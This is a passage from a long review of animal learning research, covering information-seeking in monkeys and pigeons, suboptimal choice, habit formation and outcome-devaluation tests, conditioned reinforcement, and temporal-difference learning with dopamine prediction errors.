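These experiments do not show that animals want information for itself. A signal may have to be informative to become a conditioned reinforcer, but the animal may still want it only because of the food it predicts.

### Monkeys that choose to know

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two macaque monkeys chose between coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. A symbol then appeared for 2.25 seconds, followed by either about 1 ml of water or 0.04 ml. The two amounts were equally likely whatever the monkey chose. After one target, the symbol showed which amount was coming, and after the other, the symbol was random. One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time, and the other monkey chose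 it nearly always.

Knowing in advance might have let the monkeys get more enjoyment from the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to swish it around. To test this, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added another symbol to every trial that showed the amount one and a half seconds before the water came. The monkeys then had time to prepare whichever target they chose, but still preferred to know sooner. When the experimenters switched the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

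The researchers also recorded from 47 cells that they identified as probable dopamine neurons. They had selected cells that responded to water or to signals for it. These cells tended to fire more when the informative target appeared than when the random one did. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one of each kind, a typical cell fired more on the informative trial about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

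This difference was larger in the monkey whose choices showed the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the preference was stronger, with a correlation of 0.44. The cells' responses to water showed no such relationship. This suggests that the difference reflected how much the monkeys wanted the information, not just that they had noticed it.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that the monkeys treated information as a reward in itself. But half the time, the informative target led to a symbol for a large drink. If the monkeys liked this symbol more than they disliked the one for a small drink, the good-news hypothesis would explain both their choices and their neural activity. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell these explanations apart.

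Good news may also let an animal savour a reward before it arrives. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) proposes that a pleasant surprise makes this anticipation more enjoyable. It applies the idea to a later experiment in which monkeys most preferred a target that always led to information, then one that did so half the time, then one that never did. Savouring could also explain why people care more about advance information when they must wait longer for the reward.

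### Giving up food for a signal

In all these experiments, animals got the same amount of reward whether or not they chose to be informed. A persistent preference for information is more surprising when it reduces the reward. In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall offered eight hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. After a bird pecked one, a colour appeared for ten seconds, and then food either came or did not.

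| Option | Colour that follows | How often it appears | How often food comes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled | A | 20% | Always |
| Signalled | B | 80% | Never |
| Unsignalled | C | 20% | Half the time |
| Unsignalled | D | 80% | Half the time |

In 100 choices, the signalled option gives about 20 meals and the unsignalled option about 50, so a bird that always chooses the signalled option gets about 60% fewer meals than it could have. After 12 sessions, the pigeons chose the signalled option 97% of the time. They still preferred it when Stagner and Zentall switched the sides, so they weren't just favouring one key.

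The birds could also tell which option gave more food. In the last part of the experiment, food followed colours A and B equally often, 20% of the time each, so the colours no longer showed whether food was coming. The signalled option still gave 20 meals per 100 choices, but the pigeons now chose it only 12% of the time. The sure-food signal had therefore caused their earlier preference for the option that gave less food.

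Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because two-thirds of the trials offered only one option, so the birds had to sample both. These forced trials may even strengthen the preference. *Effects of methamphetamine on signalled probability in rats using concurrent chains* (2026) describes an experiment in which pigeons that had forced trials chose poorly, whereas those without them ranged from nearly always choosing the better option to nearly always choosing the worse one.

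Other laboratories have found similar losses. According to *When Good News Leads to Bad Choices* (2016), Stephen Kendall had shown by 1974 that pigeons sometimes choose an option that gives food half the time over one that gives it every time. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017), birds earned an average of 51 rewards over five sessions when signals were available and 92 when they were not.

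### Why the pigeons choose badly

Uncertainty reduction does not explain these choices well. At a 20% chance of food, the signals remove only 0.72 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit at 50%. Yet the pigeons' preference was stronger than in an earlier experiment, where birds chose between signalled food on 50% of trials and unsignalled food on 75%. Those birds chose the signalled option 69% of the time and gave up only a third of the food available.

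Stagner and Zentall suggested that the preference comes from the contrast between what the colour signals and what the bird expected. A bird that chooses the signalled option expects food on 20% of trials. Colour A raises this to 100%, a gain of 80 percentage points, while colour B lowers it to zero, a loss of 20. But B appears four times as often, so the average gain and the average loss are both 16 points. Contrast therefore explains the preference only if one large gain affects the bird more than four small losses of the same total size.

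*Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (2016) argues that pigeons respond to how good a signal is and largely ignore how often it appears. They would then treat the signalled option as certain food and the unsignalled one as food half the time. This would also explain the choices of Kendall's birds. Both options could lead to certain food, so the birds would have no strong reason to prefer the one that always did.

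Dunn, Pisklak and colleagues (2023) present a more precise account in *Suboptimal choice*, called the signal-for-good-news model. It builds on the idea of delay reduction, which holds that a signal is reinforcing to the extent that it indicates a shorter wait for food. The model extends this idea to cases where food may not come at all. When food is both delayed and uncertain, a signal that it is definitely coming provides extra conditioned reinforcement. The model combines this with the amount of food from each option. It has no adjustable parameters, so its predictions come directly from the details of an experiment. These predictions closely fitted 128 results from 33 publications on pigeons and starlings.

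McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024) tested a new prediction of the model in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*. They gave pigeons the same 20% and 50% chances of food, with signals lasting 20 seconds. When a single peck made the choice, the birds chose the signalled option 92% of the time. When they had to keep pecking for an average of 30 seconds before a choice took effect, they chose it only 20% of the time. As in Fantino's experiments, a long choice period makes any colour a sign that food is closer, so the sure-food signal has less of an advantage.

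A rival model by Paul Cunningham and Timothy Shahan also predicts that longer choice periods should make pigeons choose better. In their account, animals base their choices partly on how often food comes and partly on how much a signal reveals about when it will come. The model can fit McDevitt's results, but only with parameter values quite different from those that fitted earlier experiments.

Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues offered an explanation based on foraging. In the wild, an animal that learns its prey has escaped can give up at once and look for something else. Animals may therefore ignore the time after bad news when they choose, even in a laboratory where they have to wait through it.

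This assumption can also explain the reversal that McDevitt and colleagues found. Suppose a choice takes one second, and ignore the gaps between trials. In 100 choices of the signalled option, the bird counts 100 seconds of choosing and 20 waits of 20 seconds, for 20 meals, or one every 25 seconds. For the unsignalled option, it counts 100 seconds of choosing and 100 waits of 20 seconds, for 50 meals, or one every 42 seconds, so the signalled option seems better. If each choice takes 30 seconds, the same calculation gives one meal every 170 seconds for the signalled option and one every 100 seconds for the unsignalled option, so the preference reverses.

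These explanations differ on what the pigeons want. On the foraging account, the birds try to get as much food as they can but miscount the time it takes. On the good-news account, the signal is itself a reward, strong enough to make up for the missing food.

### Rats, goldfish and people

Species differ in how much food they give up for information. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it provides 80% less food than the alternative. Rats seem more sensitive than birds to the loss of food. In some experiments they have given up at least 20% of their food, but in others they did not prefer the informative option when it gave less.

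Rats may also need the anterior cingulate cortex to persist in these choices. *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2025) found that switching off neurons in this region made animals less persistent in pursuing rewards signalled with certainty, but did not change how much the reward itself motivated them.

Goldfish seem to have no preference for useless information. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) contrasts them with mammals and birds, and suggests that the preference may depend on a more developed pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals. This is speculative, since goldfish differ from pigeons and monkeys in many other ways.

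Evidence about people is mixed. McDevitt and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid money or endured pain for information that could not change the outcome. But in two touchscreen experiments with 30 people each, participants showed no preference for information and chose almost entirely according to the chance of winning. The waits in these two experiments lasted at most four seconds, which may have left little time to enjoy good news or to worry. In two further experiments, people preferred a shape that sometimes announced a win and avoided one that sometimes announced a loss.

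An interest in useless information may have evolved because information is usually useful. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, compared several theories of how this interest could help animals in natural environments. They found that the value humans and animals place on information is well suited to helping in several of these ways at once. This would explain why the interest exists, but it doesn't imply that each animal seeks information in order to use it.

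### When the signal outweighs the food

In Stagner and Zentall's experiment, pigeons chose a signal over more food, although the signal was still followed by food every time. Tests without food cannot show this preference. Skinner's rats worked for a noise when no food was available, so they had only effort to lose. If the good-news account is right, a conditioned reinforcer can outweigh the primary reinforcer it depends on, even while the two are still being paired.

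*Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) finds the good-news account less convincing because it would require a learned reward to be much more powerful than the food behind it. But the pigeons chose between signalled food and a larger amount of unsignalled food, so the signal only had to be worth more than the extra food. Accounts based on uncertainty have the same difficulty, because they would require a small amount of information to make up for that extra food.

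The pigeons' preference disappeared when colour A stopped reliably signalling food, so the signal's value still depended on what it predicted. Gambling experiments in rats can also test whether such choices depend on how much the animal currently wants the food. In *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice* (2026), rats chose between options that could bring sugar pellets or time-outs. When lights and sounds accompanied wins, filling the rats up on pellets beforehand did not change which options they chose. The rats may have valued the lights and sounds apart from the sugar, or they may have repeated their usual choices out of habit.

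## Habits and goals: what outcome-devaluation tests show

A week after moving house, a man may leave work and find himself driving to his old address. He doesn't want to go there, but after years of driving home, reaching the junction triggers the turn. If he were driving there because he missed the place, the journey would look the same until roadworks blocked the usual road, and then he would look for another route.

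Much of the behaviour that might show useful things becoming ends could instead be habit. Examples include Allport's rats, which kept working for food when they were full, and sign-trackers, which keep gnawing a lever. The devaluation test can help to separate habits from goal-directed actions, which weaken when the animal no longer wants their outcome.

### How the test works

In the usual version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions, the rat refuses the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections but on different days, so they are less likely to associate the two. Finally, all the rats are tested with the lever back in place, but pressing it produces no pellets.

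The test delivers no pellets, so it cannot teach the rat that pressing now leads to something nasty. A rat that presses less than the controls must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that the pellets are bad. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes this test as the main method of identifying habits.

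Some experimenters instead let the animal eat its fill of the food. They usually compare this with letting it eat its fill of a different food, because a full animal may press less for anything.

### A hundred presses or five hundred

Hull's followers had held that food strengthens a connection between a situation and a response. On that view, a trained rat presses because it is in front of the lever, and putting it off the food somewhere else should not change its pressing until it earns more food. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981 with hungry rats that had pressed a lever for sucrose pellets. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that rats that had become ill after eating the pellets pressed less in the test than rats that had experienced pellets and illness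 separately. The rats had therefore been pressing to get the pellets, and in that sense knew that pressing produced them.

In 1982 Adams trained some rats until they had earned 100 pellets, one for each press, and others until they had earned 500. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed about as much as its controls. With enough practice, pressing no longer seemed to depend on the value of its outcome.

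Dickinson discussed these results in a 1985 paper on what he called behavioural autonomy. The phrase resembles Allport's functional autonomy but means something different. Allport thought a motive could become independent of an older one. In Dickinson's well-trained rats, pressing was independent of the food's value, which does not imply that the rats had a new motive for pressing.

### Why practice loosens the link with food

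Dickinson proposed that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences its outcomes varying with what it does. The more obvious explanation of habit is that repetition stamps in the response. Early in training, a rat presses rapidly at some times and hardly at all at others, and gets more food when it presses more. A practised rat presses and gets food at steady rates. It rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so its knowledge that pressing causes food weakens and pressing becomes a habit.

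This would explain why interval schedules favour habits. Pressing faster on such a schedule brings hardly any more food, so the rat could easily miss the connection between pressing and food. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained on a ratio schedule but not in those trained on an interval schedule.

Choice should have the opposite effect, because a rat that can work for either of two foods keeps switching between responses and so keeps learning that each food comes only when it works for it. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats trained with such a choice remained sensitive to devaluation after long training, whereas rats with only one response did not. Ulrike Klossek and colleagues got a similar result in 2011 with young children who worked to see video clips. After watching one clip until they were tired of it, children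 trained with a choice preferred the action that produced the other clip. Children who had practised each action separately chose the two equally, although both groups had performed the actions equally often during training.

Bouton reports results that fit Dickinson's account less well. His laboratory trained rats to press a lever only while a tone was on. The tone lasted 30 seconds, and pellets became available every 30 seconds on average, so about half the tones ended without a pellet. Even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluation still reduced pressing. In other experiments, where the lever was available throughout the session, about 360 rewarded presses were enough to produce a habit.

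The researchers then let some rats earn a pellet in every tone and others in only half the tones, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same for both groups. The rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit and the others did not. Both groups pressed during the tone, when pressing could earn food, and rarely outside it, so both should have experienced a strong relationship between pressing and food. On Dickinson's account, the unrewarded tones should, if anything, have weakened that relationship and made a habit more likely in the second group.

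Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can predict the reward. This fits the experiments with tones, but when the signal was the lever sliding into the cage, rats formed a habit even if only half the insertions led to food. He suggests that a lever may be harder to ignore than a tone, but says the difference is not fully understood. Both accounts imply that counting repetitions is a poor way to predict when an action will become a habit.

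### Changing what the action does

A goal-directed action should also weaken if it stops causing its outcome, even if the outcome is as desirable as ever. Contingency degradation tests this by changing the relationship between action and outcome. The usual measure is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. During training, pressing a key earned a reward 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned a reward 60% of the time, but not pressing now earned one 90% of the time. ΔP fell to −0.3, and the best policy was not to press. Someone who kept pressing would seem to be acting from habit.

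People may also persist in this test because they haven't noticed that the rewards changed, rather than out of habit. Pressing earns the same reward as before, so a person who presses at every opportunity never discovers that doing nothing now earns more. Solomon's dogs were in a similar position when they kept jumping after he had turned off the shock. Most people pause occasionally, which gives them a chance to notice, but Molinero and colleagues found that their participants differed widely in how well they recognized the change.

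In their first experiment, fifty students practised with one shape on a screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. By the end of training, they pressed at about 90% of opportunities for both shapes. When the rule changed, they cut this to 38% for the well-practised shape and 36% for the other. If practice had created a habit, they should have kept pressing much more often for the well-practised shape. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

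### The search for habits in people

These failures followed a longer series that used devaluation. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing. For years this was the only human counterpart of Adams's result.

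*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to produce the same effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A square on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. A habit should have made the group with more practice keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, but it did so no more than the other group. The other experiments used loud noises instead of shocks, a task in which people had to withhold responses for outcomes that had lost their value, and two versions of Tricomi's experiment.

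*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* notes that people kept responding to some extent for devalued outcomes in all five experiments, especially the two based on Tricomi's. This could be habit, but the amount of such responding did not depend on the amount of training.

Eva Pool and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a study at several sites, published in 2022. Their planned analysis again found similar results after one day and three days of training. They then sorted participants by their behavior and found that most people in both groups had barely changed their responses after eating their fill. They concluded that the task was so good at creating habits that one day was enough. Rani Gera and colleagues reached the same conclusion after repeating the experiment with people in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done.

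Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think most of these people were still pursuing the snack. They had eaten a lot of it, but they knew they could take their winnings home and would not have to eat during the test. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed because they had nothing else to do. On average, participants liked the snack less after eating it, but many individuals' liking could have hardly changed. In Gera's data, the people in whom eating had reduced liking for the snack least also looked most habitual.

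To test this explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then told them that one of the two outcomes would cost them money. Training time again made no difference, but this time most participants stopped working for the devalued outcome. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalyzed Pool's and Gera's data and again found that people looked more habitual when devaluation had been less effective.

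This is good evidence that the snack experiments overestimated habit, but the participants may still have had habits and overridden them to avoid losing money. Researchers have found clearer signs of habit by giving people no time to override it. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise one set of responses and then learn a different set. When forced to answer quickly, they often produced the old response, but they gave the new one when they had longer to prepare.

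Habits may also form without rewards. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave, and in another task gave no external reward. Choosing an option more often during training made the choice more habitual later. But they found no evidence that their measure of habit agreed with other measures, including devaluation and contingency degradation tests, or with people's reports of their habits in daily life. So someone who seems habitual on one test may not on another.

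### Better evidence from rats and mice

In animal experiments too, pressing that survives devaluation may mean only that the devaluation failed or that the animals were confused.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tried to rule out both explanations. They trained rats with two levers and two signals, each a combination of sound and light that showed which lever would earn sugar pellets. Some of the rats then learned to dislike the pellets. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as the others and still chose the correct lever for each signal, so they weren't confused. When presses produced pellets again, these rats pressed less than the others and left more pellets uneaten, so the devaluation had worked.

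In a further experiment, Turner and Balleine kept one signal reliable but made the other lead to food only half the times it appeared. Rats that disliked the pellets pressed less during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. The same rats therefore showed both a goal-directed action and a habit in a single session, which is hard to explain by saying that they still wanted the pellets.

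*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that mice with only two days of practice on an interval schedule pressed less after filling up on their usual flavour. Mice with seven days of practice pressed about as much whichever flavour they had drunk. In another test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds as long as the mouse did not press, and each press restarted the clock. The mice with more practice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

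The experimenters then silenced neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, using a virus that made the neurons respond to a silencing drug. Well-practised mice became sensitive to both tests again. They must still have been able to tell that they had had enough of the drink, so failed devaluation cannot easily explain why other well-practised mice ignored the devaluation. The mice also still knew what pressing did. This fits Bouton's view that a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. In his experiments, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings could restore that control.

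### Persisting without wanting

When a well-practised rat keeps pressing a lever for food it now dislikes, wanting the food no longer explains the pressing. The rat can be pressing out of habit, without valuing the lever, the click it makes or the act of pressing. Similarly, a man who drives to his old address by mistake doesn't value the turn at the junction, and will probably be annoyed that he made it.

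*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* shows that a rat can keep working for a food after it has come to want that food less. During the test, rats that had learned to dislike the food pressed the lever that had earned it as often as the other rats did, but they went less often to the place where it used to arrive.

An action can persist after its outcome is devalued even when it is neither a habit nor aimed at something new. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to make two responses in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to earn sugar water. Half the rats became ill just after a session with the sugar water, and the other half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar water. In a test the next day, neither response produced anything. The rats that had become ill at once made the second response less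 often than the others, but made the first just as often.

The first response was a means to a means, and it seemed to no longer depend on the sugar. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats made the first response less. Apparently they had to taste the sugar to learn that they no longer liked it, much as Balleine's full rats had to taste food on a full stomach. Until then, they kept making the first response to get something they thought they wanted. An early step towards a reward can therefore look independent of it only because the animal has not yet learned that the reward has changed.

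To tell a habit from a new desire, the experimenter has to give the animal another way to get what it might desire. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a rat that pressed a lever for a light followed by food and has since fully learned to dislike the food.

| What moves the rat | The old lever still turns on the light | Only a new response turns on the light |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the food | Presses less | Does not learn the response |
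| Habit | Keeps pressing | Does not learn the response |
| Wanting the light | Keeps pressing | Learns the response |

Experiments that offer only the old lever, which include nearly all those on overtraining, cannot separate the last two rows.

### Working for the cue when the food has gone bad

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran the more informative test in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. Their rats pressed a new lever for a cue to sugar water, even though they had learned to dislike the sugar water. This result fits only the last row of the table.

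Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the test with a lever and a chain. One produced a one-second cue that had signalled flavoured sugar pellets, and the other produced a control cue that had not. The experimenters had paired the pellets with illness for some of the rats until those rats stopped eating them. They also removed the food cup. The rats responded more for the food cue than for the control cue, and disliking the pellets made no detectable difference.

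The experiment used only eleven rats and could easily have missed a moderate effect of devaluation. The comparison between the two cues also combined rats that disliked the pellets with rats that still liked them. But Burke and colleagues found the same pattern in the control group of a second experiment. Other rats in that experiment had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps link cues with the value of what follows them. These rats had learned as well as the controls that the cue signalled food, yet they would not work for the cue.

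Burke and colleagues then tried to separate a cue's association with a particular food from its general association with something good. They paired light A with, say, banana pellets and light B with grape pellets, two flavours the rats liked equally. Next they presented A with a sound X, and B with a sound Y, and gave banana pellets after both pairs. Animals usually learn little about a signal when another already predicts what follows. X added nothing, because A already predicted banana. Y signalled that the flavour would be banana rather than grape, but B already predicted something good, so Y should have become linked to the banana flavour without gaining much general value of its own.

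The five rats in this experiment worked for Y as much as for A, and more than for X. In a related experiment, which Burke and colleagues published in full in 2008, normal rats stopped working for a cue like Y once the experimenters devalued the pellets. So a cue can reinforce a new response either by bringing a particular food to mind, in which case its power depends on the rat still liking that food, or by having a more general value that remains after the food is devalued.

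That general value might still depend on wanting food. Burke's rats were hungry during the test, and had learned only that one flavour of pellet was bad. A cue that meant "something good to eat" could still have attracted them, as a restaurant sign attracts a hungry person who dislikes one dish on the menu. A 2007 experiment by Laura Corbit and colleagues gives this reading some support. They studied Estes's finding that a cue for food makes rats work harder at something else. The form of this effect that did not depend on the particular food disappeared when the rats were no longer hungry. Testing whether rats that are not hungry will learn a new response to obtain a cue would show whether the cue's reinforcing power also depends on hunger.

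In Burke's study, the rats' dislike of the food may also not have carried over to the test, because they became ill after eating in their home cages but worked for the cue in a different chamber. Studies of sign-tracking have the same possible problem. Turner and Balleine avoided it by offering the pellets again in the test chamber.

The cue may have kept a stored value that the rats did not revise when the food was devalued. If so, the cue was a reward in its own right for as long as that value lasted, but this would not show that the value is permanent. It also would not show that the rats were trying to produce the cue, since a cue may reinforce a response without being a goal.

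### Cues further from the food

Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla had found in 1975 that responding to a cue can depend even less on the food's value if the cue has never come directly before food. They used second-order conditioning, in which the experimenter pairs one cue with food, then pairs a new cue with the first without giving any food. The rats learned to respond to both cues. Holland and Rescorla then devalued the food in two ways, one of which was to let the rats eat their fill. The rats responded less to the first cue but kept responding to the second.

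Rigoli concludes that the first cue was partly a means to food and partly an incentive in itself, while the second had become fully independent of food. Similar experiments with fear give this conclusion some support. Rats learned that one cue signalled shock and that another signalled the first cue. Experimenters then presented the first cue without shock until it no longer frightened the rats, but the second cue still frightened them.

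Full independence is a strong conclusion to draw from these reactions. The second cue may simply have triggered the response that the rats were making to the first cue when they learned about the second, without bringing any food to mind. That response would then be the Pavlovian equivalent of a habit, and the rats could have kept responding to the cue without wanting it. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested the separate question of whether rats would learn something new to get the cue after the food had lost its value.

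## Value functions: conditioned reinforcement in reinforcement-learning algorithms

Rats that work for a cue to a food they now dislike may be relying on a value they stored earlier and have not revised. Many reinforcement-learning programs store values in much the same way. Programmers must specify the exact rule for updating these values, so we can calculate how strongly a signal will reinforce behaviour at each step and when it will stop reinforcing it.

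The best-known rule is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses a rat in a maze to illustrate a difficulty that the rule helps with. A wrong turn may lead to a dead end only many steps later, so the rat has trouble learning which turn was the mistake. Temporal-difference learning provides feedback at every step by comparing the prediction at one moment with the prediction at the next.

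### How a critic trains a policy

The program keeps a value function V, which estimates the total future reward to expect from each state. A state is the agent's situation, such as its position in a maze. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the program calculates the temporal-difference error δ and uses it to correct its estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

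V(s) is the value of the state the agent has just left, and V(s′) is that of the state it has reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. The error is positive if the step went better than V(s) predicted and negative if it went worse.

Engineers call the part of the program that holds V the critic, and they often call the policy the actor. The same error trains the policy:

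θ ← θ + βδ ∇ log π(a | s)

This is the simple policy-gradient rule described earlier, with δ in place of the total reward and β as the step size. A positive error makes the action more probable. A state with a higher value can therefore act as a conditioned reinforcer, making the action that led to it more probable before any reward has arrived.

### A token worth working for

Suppose an agent presses a lever to get a token and then exchanges the token for food, which gives a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at zero. The program updates the value of the starting state when the agent gets the token, then updates the value of the token state when the food is due. After three trials, the experimenter stops delivering the food.

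| Trial | Food | Error on reaching the token | Error when food is due | Value of start afterwards | Value of token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | No | 0.34 | −0.88 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 5 | No | −0.23 | −0.44 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

On the first trial, the token has no value, so getting it does not reinforce pressing. The food then raises the token's value to 0.5. On the second trial, getting the token produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which strengthens pressing before the food arrives. If the agent was equally likely to press or not press, and β is 1, the probability of pressing rises from 50% to 61%.

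If the food continued, the token's value would approach 1 and the starting state's value would approach 0.9, so both errors would approach zero. The agent would keep pressing because its policy had already changed, but the token would no longer strengthen the press. In this model, a signal reinforces only while it is better than the critic predicted.

When the food stops on trial 4, the token still reinforces pressing, with an error of 0.34. The starting state's value rises even though pressing no longer leads to food. On trial 5, the token's value has fallen below the starting state's value, so getting the token punishes pressing.

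The model also explains why rats gave up running sooner after John Seward and Nissim Levy had put them directly into the empty food box. Suppose that after trial 3 the experimenter hands the agent a token but gives no food in exchange. The token's value halves to 0.44, but the starting state's value stays at 0.45. The next time the agent presses and gets a token, the error is 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.45, or about −0.06, so the press is punished instead of reinforced, as it would otherwise have been.

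Value spreads back to the earlier steps of a chain trial by trial, and discounting makes it smaller the further back it goes. If the discount of 0.9 applies to every ten seconds, a one-minute link roughly halves the value, as in the earlier illustration of a five-colour chain. An agent that waits ten seconds loses a tenth of its present state's value. That value is small early in the chain, so the agent loses little by pausing there, as pigeons do.

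### How long a token works without food

The same equations apply to a new-response test. Give the trained agent a lever it has never used, which produces the token and nothing else. If V₀ is the token's value at the start of the test, the error on the n-th press is

δₙ = γV₀ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻² (1 − nα)

This is positive until n reaches 1/α. With a learning rate of 0.1, the token reinforces the first nine presses, has no effect on the tenth, and punishes every press after that. Skinner's rats showed roughly this pattern when they pressed for the noise of an empty dispenser and slowed down within a session.

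If the agent keeps pressing, the errors eventually add up to zero, because the new lever's value starts at zero and returns to zero, and each change in it is α times an error. The critic's negative errors therefore cancel all the reinforcement that the token gave. In this model, a token is a forecast of food, and it stops reinforcing once the agent has enough experience to correct the forecast.

In the simple model, the number of reinforced presses depends only on α, not on V₀. A buzzer paired with water on every trial should therefore keep reinforcing presses for as long as one paired with water only occasionally, but Donald Zimmerman got much more persistence by making the water occasional. The model also does not explain why Skinner's rat pressed again after two days of rest, because nothing in the equations restores a lost value.

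### A stored value and a plan

Suppose that after trial 3 the agent eats the food somewhere else and becomes ill, so the food is now worth nothing to it. The token's value is still 0.88, because the rule changes a state's value only when the agent passes through that state. A new lever that produces the token would still give an error of 0.79 on the first press. This is a simple explanation of why the rats in Parkinson's study pressed a new lever to get a cue for sugar water they had come to dislike.

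A planner stores what leads to what and how much each outcome is currently worth, and combines them when it has to choose. If it has stored that the token leads to food and that the food is now worth nothing, it calculates at once that the token is worth nothing too. Researchers call this kind of planning model-based, because it uses a model of the environment, and they call the stored-value method model-free.

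The actor and the critic also correspond to two results of devaluation tests. Habitual pressing of an old lever could come from the actor's unchanged policy, while learning a new response for the cue could come from the critic's outdated value for the cue. The critic will correct this value after the rat has met the cue several times without getting anything it wants.

A purely stored value cannot explain everything that cues do, as the experiment with salt-deprived rats showed, so animals probably use both methods.

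### The dopamine evidence

Temporal-difference learning became a theory of the brain because of recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Schultz and colleagues report that before training, most of these neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

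These are the errors that the equations predict. An unexpected reward gives a positive error, a fully expected one gives none, and a missing one gives a negative error. The light gives a positive error because nothing predicts when it will come on. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded this way, with similar responses to a piece of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal learning from such a general signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

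They also predicted that if one light led to a second light and then to a reward, the neurons would, after training, respond only to the first light. If the experimenter then left out the second light, firing would drop when that light was due, as it does when juice is missing. On this account, the brain treats a missing conditioned reinforcer as a loss before the reward itself fails to arrive.

Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. Animals usually learn nothing about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the new cue, as they would if the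 activation had supplied the missing error.

Learning about a cue does not always give it value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which dopamine neurons were activated while rats were learning that one event followed another. The rats learned what the cues led to, even when that was another cue with no value, but the cues did not acquire value of their own. This is hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine directly gives value to whatever came before it.

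Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, measured dopamine release while rats chose between food and sugar solution after filling up on one of them. Dopamine signals for the devalued reward fell quickly and returned to their earlier pattern when the rats were hungry again. The simple model could explain a weaker response to the food itself, because the reward r may depend on hunger. But if the response to a cue falls before the animal has tasted the food in its new state, something besides the stored value must also affect the signal.

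### A challenge from mice

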